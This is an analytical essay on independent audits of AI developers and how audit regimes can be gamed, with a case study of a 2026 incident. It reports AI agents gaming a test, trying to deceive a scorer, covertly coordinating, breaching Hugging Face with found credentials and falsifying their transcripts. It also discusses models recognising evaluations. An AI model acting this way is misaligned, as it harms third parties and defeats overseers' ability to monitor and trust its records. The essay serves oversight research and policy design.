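On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028. California has passed voluntary rules, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. Both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers.

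| Rule | Who selects | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who receives the report | Back-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Developer, which sends redacted copies to the state and publishes one | None in the audit section |
| California's SB 813, voluntary assessment | AI company | AI company may pay, at market rates | Whatever the company agrees to show | No rule for individual assessments | None |
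| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit of large developers | Developer | Developer | Necessary records, staff and systems | Developer, which sends copies to federal officials and publishes a redacted one | None in the audit section |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of the largest developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, in practice | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Federal official and developer at the same time; redacted copy for the public | An official can order a repeat |

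The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But an auditor that writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. The audit section does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor or stop a developer from replacing one whose early findings it dislikes.

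The state attorney general and the emergency management agency receive a report that the developer has redacted. Even if they ask to see more, the Act gives them access only "with redactions". Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' full reports but still could not rely on them.

An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. This should make it harder to pay for an audit and never post it, as some New York employers reportedly did. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

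California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires much less. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO must manage its conflicts of interest and report to the state every year on its methods, but no company has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

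Under an early draft of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer sued over harm from a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence, not as conclusive. That makes a lenient audit less valuable to a developer, but it also gives honest developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

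Connecticut has kept a legal reward in a pilot scheme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this scheme, among others, because the developer would typically select and pay the IVO. The essay was written before SB 813 became law and describes that bill as having failed. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing law.

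### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill with two levels of outside checks. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The rules on choosing and paying the auditor are nearly the same as in Illinois. But the bill would require the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

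Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed IVO. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, which is harder than checking whether the company follows them. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not rewrite or delay the Under Secretary's copy. It would also have to disclose any limits on its access.

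The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. This is the closest thing to a back-check in any of these rules, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the work, so the Under Secretary could ask an IVO to confirm its own conclusions. Repeat assessments would also happen only on the Under Secretary's order, so IVOs, unlike Gujarat's auditors, would not face a known risk of a check on every report.

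Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. Competition could lead IVOs to build better tests, as supporters hope, but it could also lead them to offer easier ones. The Under Secretary could refuse an applicant with weak methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The GAO would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

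The bill was still before Congress in mid-September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If it passes, it may end Illinois's audits before they begin. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois Act among the state laws that the bill's pre-emption clause is aimed at.

### Would reputation keep auditors honest?

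Supporters of letting companies hire their auditors rely partly on reputation to keep auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But auditors also have a reputation among their clients, and in Gujarat, where plants hired their own auditors, leniency helped auditors win business. AI companies may want a more credible auditor if investors and large customers read the reports, but heavy redaction would make the reports less useful to those readers.

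An auditor deciding whether to file a false report faces a choice like that of a supplier deciding whether to break a rule. Suppose a developer's contract is worth $1 million in profit to an audit firm, and an honest report would lose it. The regulator back-checks one audit in five, and a back-check has an 80% chance of exposing a false report. The firm then has a 16% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be at least $6.25 million to deter it. Losing its licence might cost a firm with ten such clients $10 million in a year, but a firm with one client would lose only $1 million.

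If the regulator assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, the auditor no longer loses the contract by reporting honestly. A company could still bribe the auditor, so the regulator would need back-checks. Assignment is also practical for the thousands of makers of high-risk applications, since Gujarat did much the same for 233 plants. The EU already lets its AI Office appoint auditors for the AI systems the office supervises.

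Pooled fees remove the auditor's financial dependence on any one client. But if suppliers still choose their auditors, lenient auditors get more work from the pool. A flat fee also has to cover the cost of a proper audit, which is hard to arrange for frontier developers because their systems differ widely. The regulator might do better to pay for an agreed number of hours.

Licensing keeps out unqualified firms, but it does little to stop qualified firms from writing false reports unless someone rechecks the work. Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates that they could lose. European notified bodies also need government approval, and one certified the French company that sold fraudulent breast implants.

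Rotation is probably the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because a firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. Three former heads of the SEC, the US securities regulator, recommended mandatory rotation for company auditors, but Congress left it out of the 2002 reform. Changing auditors also wastes what the old one has learned about a complicated company. Rotation would be more useful if the new auditor had to recheck some of the old one's findings, because the old auditor would know in advance that its work would be checked.

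### Would insurers do better?

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to IVOs. The developer would still pay for its own supervision, but an insurer that overlooked a serious risk would have to pay for the resulting harm. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless wilful misconduct is proved by or on behalf of someone who was killed or seriously injured. Some protection is arguably justified, because few firms would take the work if one missed fault could bankrupt them. But under the bill a careless IVO would risk little more than its licence.

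Insurance fits moderate harms better than catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion. An inspection that halves the risk saves society $5 million a year on average, but saves the insurer only $500,000. If the inspection costs $2 million, the insurer will not pay for it. Insurers also have little experience of AI disasters to base their prices on.

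An insurer also has no reason to look for harm that will never lead to a claim. Rejected applicants who don't know that a hiring tool marked them down are unlikely to sue. Insurance could still be useful alongside audits, particularly for cyberattacks and accidents where the victims know who harmed them.

### Expertise, secrecy and too few auditors

Developers know which specialists can examine their models, and a regulator might assign somebody who cannot. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even experts struggle to build evaluations that measure what they intend. The risk of assigning an unqualified auditor is a good reason to limit the lottery to qualified firms, and perhaps to let a developer reject one name if it gives reasons, but not to let the developer make the final choice. The FRONTIER Act would also let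 an IVO hire specialists for parts of an assessment while staying responsible for the whole.

In Gujarat, the audit firms already knew how to measure pollution but lacked an incentive to do it honestly. AI auditors may lack skill as well as independence, and changing who pays them will not make them more skilled.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for back-checks than for the choice of auditor. Unreleased models and security weaknesses are sensitive whoever selects the auditor, but a back-check requires a second team to see them. The Illinois Act lets developers restrict auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, which limits leaks but could prevent a second team from tracing how the first reached its conclusions. A locked archive on the developer's premises could solve this. The FRONTIER Act would require both the IVO and the developer to keep supporting materials for five years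 and show them to federal officials on request.

The shortage of auditors is the hardest objection to answer. Evaluators already embedded at AI companies have relevant experience, but some have worked on terms that the companies negotiated. If only two or three firms qualify, and conflicts of interest rule out one of them, choosing the auditor by lottery is almost meaningless. The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a bad auditor's licence, because nobody could take over its work. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers at least a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence. That allows time for others to enter the market but does not guarantee that any will.

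Better pay might attract more auditors. In Gujarat, the reform paid nearly twice the usual price for an audit, and in both years more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. But training people to assess frontier models will take longer than finding technicians to test a chimney. An AI regulator may therefore have to start by assigning auditors to recheck a few claims, while developers still choose their main auditors.

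## How can each regime be gamed?

Suppliers game self-certification mostly by loosening the rule or choosing the evidence, and they game audits by controlling what the auditor sees. An AI model may also behave differently in a test even if its supplier never meant it to.

### Loosening the promise

The easiest way to avoid signing a false declaration is to fall outside the rule that requires one. Suppliers can use Article 6(3) of the AI Act to do this, and most of the employers that answered researchers' questions about New York's hiring-software law said it didn't apply to them.

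A regulator can audit a random sample of exemptions, as it would any other claims. Suppose suppliers have registered 600 exemptions, and the regulator checks the reasoning behind a random 60 and rejects 12. It can estimate that about 120 of the 600 are wrong, with an interval of roughly 65 to 190. The audit would still miss suppliers that register nothing.

A supplier that accepts the rule can still promise so little that the promise is hard to break. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate safeguards for models with advanced cyber capabilities", while another promises that if a model solves more than 40% of the tasks in a named test, two named safeguards will be working before release. An auditor can check the second promise with a test log and a release date, but could spend months arguing about whether the first was kept. Vague wording can have this effect even if it is not deliberate,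 and nobody has shown that it was deliberate in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

A law can let a company choose its commitments and still require each one to name a measurement, a threshold, an action and a deadline. An auditor could review the draft and mark the sentences that no evidence could contradict. A company could still make precise promises that are too lenient. The approach also fails where no good measurement exists, which OpenAI said was the case for long-range autonomy.

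A developer can also change its framework just before it would breach it. Suppose its new model will probably cross a threshold in March, but the safeguards required at that threshold will not be ready until June. The developer can raise the threshold in February and release the model in March without violating its framework. California's SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes a justification. The justification may be sound, since companies set many thresholds before they knew much about the models. OpenAI's release-day clarification in the GPT-5.3-Codex case was milder, though no outsider could have applied the clarified rule beforehand.

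One remedy is to hold each model to the framework that was in force when its training began. The developer could tighten its rules at any time, but a looser rule would apply only to later models unless the regulator agreed to an exception. A developer that plans ahead could still loosen the framework before training starts, though it would then know less about what the model could do. Another drawback is that a badly designed rule would stay in force for months.

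### Choosing favourable tests

A supplier that runs many tests can report only the ones that went well. One example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena, where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let some AI companies test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 in March 2025 alone, just before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

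Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The same problem affects compliance tests. Suppose a discriminatory hiring tool has a 10% chance of passing any one bias test by luck. If the supplier can choose among the results of five independent tests, it has a 41% chance of at least one pass to put in its file. With 27 tests, the chance is 94%.

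Companies can also choose a different model for each test. Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that Meta's team had done this with Llama 4 and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a startup.

The usual countermeasure is to register tests before running them and report every result, as medical researchers do with drug trials. A regulator could also pick the test from a pool of suitable ones. Neither measure reveals practice runs that the supplier never registered. An auditor would need the supplier's raw logs or records of computer use to find those.

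### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Companies that can predict audit dates can behave well just on those dates. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure soot and dust only once every six days, because daily measurement is expensive. The EPA publishes the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites on both monitored and unmonitored days.

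Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Two comparisons suggest that the monitoring caused the gap. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared around sites that measured every six days when their monitors closed for good.

Although the average gap was small, it was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. The limit for fine particles was then a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If ground-level pollution fell in proportion to the satellite measure, a county with 15.5 micrograms on unmonitored days would record about 14.4 on monitored days and meet the limit.

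The EPA penalises whole counties, so local governments have a reason to help game the monitoring. Zou found that, across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, public warnings asking residents to pollute less were 10% more likely on monitored days. A regulator may therefore face gaming by officials who are supposed to support it.

Daily monitoring removes the opportunity to game the schedule. The EPA estimated in 1993 that it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Extending it to all of the roughly 600 sites monitored every sixth day would have added about $12 million to a national monitoring cost of $48 million. A secret random schedule would be cheaper than daily monitoring, but whoever operated the equipment locally would know the dates.

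Even a full schedule fails if the operator can switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors stopped working on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

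An AI auditor who announces a visit for the first week of May should also ask for records from February and March. She should treat gaps in those records as findings, especially if they coincide with incidents.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when an emissions test was under way, so the company did not need to know the test date in advance. The software turned on the full emissions controls during the test and made them less effective in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

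The American regime for vehicle emissions already combined self-certification with sampling. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, carmakers must certify to the EPA that their vehicles meet the emission standards. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two further checks. Manufacturers test cars again after production, and the EPA tests a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or earlier test data. Neither check found a problem with Volkswagen.

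Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have helped, because every cheating car would have passed. A larger sample helps only if the audit has some chance of detecting a violation in the cases it examines.

Researchers found the problem by testing three cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. European studies had already measured high diesel emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show European legislators that diesels sold under the stricter American limits could be clean, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The centre's engineers ran the tests in spring 2013. A BMW met the standard, but emissions from the other two cars were far above it.

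The engineers delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to California's Air Resources Board (CARB) until September 2015 that the company had used a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment that disables emissions controls. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

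Government testing alone did not ensure that cheating was caught. Yacobucci notes that Europe relied more on government testing before sale and also missed the software. The trick was not new. The EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s, including in a 1973 case against Volkswagen.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices and told manufacturers it might require extra tests. Tests that vary are harder for a manufacturer to prepare for, but their results are noisier because traffic, weather and driving style all affect emissions. One bad reading on the road is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is weaker proof of a breach than a bad reading in the laboratory.

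### When a model recognises the test

The AI equivalent is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) calls the need to protect safety evaluations from deception the "Volkswagen problem".

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 records of AI interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning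 to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within months.

A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same in it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse requests more often when they mention being tested. This is only a correlation, and requests that look like tests may also look more harmful.
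- In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told models that a task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one task.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, found the opposite of what most people fear. Six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose, or an incorrect one, shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

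A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a regulator cannot correct for the error by assuming that every model is less safe than its result suggests. A model might also behave recklessly because it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. After an agent took harmful actions on the real internet during a test, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could not be certain how much the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

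Developers do measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal workings linked recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these numbers and objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse. The objection seems right, because a regulator needs to know the size and direction of the effect to interpret a pass.

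Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests, and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it. An AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A supplier may then run a proper test, get a misleading pass and sign a declaration in good faith. An outside auditor who uses the same kind of test will probably get the same result, and so will a back-check.

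More testing does not solve this either. Even thousands of clean test conversations say little about a model that behaves differently with real users.

Making tests more realistic is the most direct remedy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of them, and this result carries more weight because the models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. But next year's models may be able to tell the difference.

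Auditors can also examine records of real use. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between its models' behaviour in tests and in production. An auditor of a hiring tool built on a language model could analyse the scores the tool gave real applicants before the audit was announced. The model's ability to recognise tests could not affect those scores. But these records raise privacy problems, and they contain few examples of the rare, severe dangers that frontier safety tests are mainly meant to detect.

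Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment where this worked on a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that such adjustments may also directly affect a model's tendency to refuse. A change in behaviour would then not prove that awareness was the cause.

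If none of this works, an auditor can decline to give an opinion. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A law on AI audits should allow this, since an auditor forced to choose between pass and fail may well choose pass.

### Submitting a special version

Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena in 2025 shows how a supplier can pass off one product's results as another's. The entry was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version Meta had tuned to please human voters, but developers who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick got a different model.

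LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In them, the special version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AiNews reported that LMArena ranked the version developers could download below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "experimental". LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025), and LMArena changed its policies. A regulator should settle such questions beforehand by defining the product under audit as the one customers receive.

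The auditor should then get the product the way a customer does, preferably anonymously. If customers download the model, she can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the version the supplier submitted. If they use it over the internet, she never receives the file and can only compare its answers with those of the submitted version. The supplier could also change the model the day after the audit, so she would need to repeat the comparison from time to time.

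### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor who cannot be sure that the answers come from the real model may need to see inside it. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and measured how their success changed with their access to the model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing power.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 simple models for this. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, and a larger auditing network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of a model's outputs.

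In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions scored an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

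The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single layer scored 0.92. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. These auditors had learned from one kind of lie, and on other kinds the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. Extra training data sometimes lowered the score on these other kinds further. A lie detector that does well in a demonstration could therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

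The first two tasks used very small models with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial products. The pattern still helps in deciding what powers to give an inspector. For a bias audit of a hiring tool, the right to submit thousands of applications may be more useful than a look inside the model, as long as the tool's answers are genuine. Buying the tool anonymously helps ensure this. Relying on outside access alone is much riskier with a frontier developer that has a strong reason to hide a bad result.

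### Limiting the auditor's scope

A company can admit an auditor but keep the problem outside the audit's scope. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's July breach, it could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. A narrow scope can be reasonable, for example to protect security secrets, but readers of a clean report may assume that the auditor examined everything. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract also has little reason to insist on a wider scope.

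The law can set a minimum scope and let the auditor add questions as she learns more. It can also require her to list what she asked for and did not get. This list is useful even if the company had good reasons to refuse, because the regulator can decide which refusals to pursue. The list will not include records the auditor did not know existed, so she also needs confidential interviews with staff.

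| Method | Regime affected | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring oneself out of scope | Self-certification, and audits that sample from the same register | Register exemptions and check a random sample | Suppliers that register nothing |
| Vague commitments | Self-certification, and audits against the supplier's own framework | Require a measurement, threshold, action and deadline | Precise promises can be lenient, and some abilities are hard to measure |
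| Changing the framework before a breach | Self-certification, and audits against the supplier's own framework | Apply the version in force when training began | The developer can loosen it earlier |
| Choosing favourable tests | Self-certification | Register tests in advance and report every result | Private rehearsals |
| Behaving well only when watched | Audits on predictable dates | Continuous or unannounced checks | Operators can switch off monitors or warn others |
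| Designing a product to recognise tests | Both | Vary the tests and measure real use | Noisier results |
| Evaluation awareness | Both | Realistic tests, records of real use, access to internals | Models keep improving at spotting tests, and real use rarely shows severe dangers |
| Submitting a special version | Both | Obtain the product as a customer would | The supplier can change it after the audit |
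| Limiting the auditor's scope | Audits | Minimum scope in law, and a published list of refusals | Records the auditor does not know about |

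## What can be sampled when there are only a few frontier developers?

With only a few frontier developers, a regulator can visit them all and sample within each one. It could sample model versions, internal deployments, records of what AI agents did, safety decisions, or claims in a risk report. Outsiders have already examined several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

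### What to draw, and from which list

| What the auditor draws | What a random draw can reveal | The list it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Whether the developer tested versions it never released, and whether the tested version is the one in use | Every saved version |
| Internal deployments | Whether staff used a model before its tests and safeguards were finished | Access permissions and computing bills |
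| Agent transcripts | How often agents break rules, and how often monitoring misses it | Every agent run, including cancelled ones |
| Safety decisions | Whether the evidence existed when managers decided | Releases, threshold rulings, waivers and postponed tests |
| Claims in a risk report | What share of the claims the evidence supports | Every factual claim, numbered |

The lists that auditors sample from should come from systems the company needs anyway, such as billing. A safety team that compiles a list of models for the auditor can forget one or deliberately leave one out, but the company still has to pay for the computing that model used. An auditor can therefore pick computing jobs at random from the bills and ask which listed model each job ran.

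Serious misbehaviour by agents may be too rare for a random draw to catch. Suppose a developer's agents complete 2 million runs a month, and one in 10,000 involves a serious breach. A random draw of 3,000 runs has only a 26% chance of including one. If the developer's monitoring has flagged 20,000 runs, the auditor could read 500 of those and 2,500 of the rest. Reading unflagged runs can reveal breaches that the monitoring missed, but even if the auditor found none in those 2,500, there could still be up to about 2,400 among the month's unflagged runs.

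Auditors can also attack the monitoring. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees did this for three weeks at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research did the same for three weeks at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to a summary by the news site that published Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

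Random sampling suits the minor claims in a risk report better than the major ones. If an auditor checks 40 of 200 claims at random and finds four unsupported, she can estimate that about 20 are unsupported, with an interval of roughly 7 to 45. But a sample of that size has an 80% chance of missing any particular claim, so she should check every claim on which the company's conclusion depends and sample the rest. She can treat safety decisions the same way, examining every major model release, since there are few of them, and sampling the waivers.

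Many current claims may be too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is true of companies' statements about losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders should mainly produce and publish new evidence. This is a good objection to an audit that only checks companies' claims, but a weaker one to sampling transcripts, which can reveal problems that no company has made a claim about.

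### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach began with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but shared a store of software packages. On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages there as folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

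Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents uploaded malicious datasets and gained control of Hugging Face servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, largely to learn how the scorer worked.

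OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

A fairly small random sample of transcripts would probably have included one from an attacker. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, and a sample of about 130 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. With 50,000 agents, the sample would have needed a little over 200. The reader would still have had to find the relevant passage and understand it, and many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.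 A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read 5 million tokens.

In practice, a computer would have to search all the transcripts first. OpenAI later found 1,196 relevant ones with a text search for the message board's address, which was easy once someone knew about the board. Before then, a random draw could have shown what to search for.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a Redwood employee under contract to METR investigated the breach on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first planned for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

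OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The seven agreed questions also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

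The extra visits changed the evidence considerably. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack but could not be used to estimate how common it was among users of the message board. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. On that visit the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was usually the name of an agent that handed out work to others. They had thought it was a stage of a project.

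The investigators used random samples twice. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In a separate sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents (30%, with an interval of about 15% to 49%) had received work that originated with the main coordinator.

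Neither sample provides evidence about agents that never used the board, because the investigators had no list of them. An agent that cheated alone or used another channel could be missing from both.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day that the outside investigators published their 91-page report. OpenAI's report omitted the instructions the agents had received, and Forlini found almost no examples of the agents' messages in it. The investigators filled part of this gap by explaining that the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, so the agents knew they were breaking a rule.

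It also corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, which they could already generate. And it described how agents tried to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands that were not the ones the agent had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out subtler cases.

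If agents can falsify transcripts, an audit that samples them may precisely estimate what the transcripts show but misstate what the agents did. Developers would need to store the records where agents cannot alter them, and auditors would need to test that storage as well as read the records.

OpenAI's report covered more of the period before and after the attack and explained why its monitoring had failed. The investigators did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check it, so readers still have to trust OpenAI that its account of its own failures is complete.

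### The investigators' own doubts

The investigators could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, but they missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an attempt to insert malicious code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

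METR acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol could have lied in its analysis and that the investigators might not have noticed. A better design would have another company's model analyse a random sample of the same material, and have people read the passages where the two analyses differ. People should also read some passages where the analyses agree, because models from different companies may still miss some of the same things.

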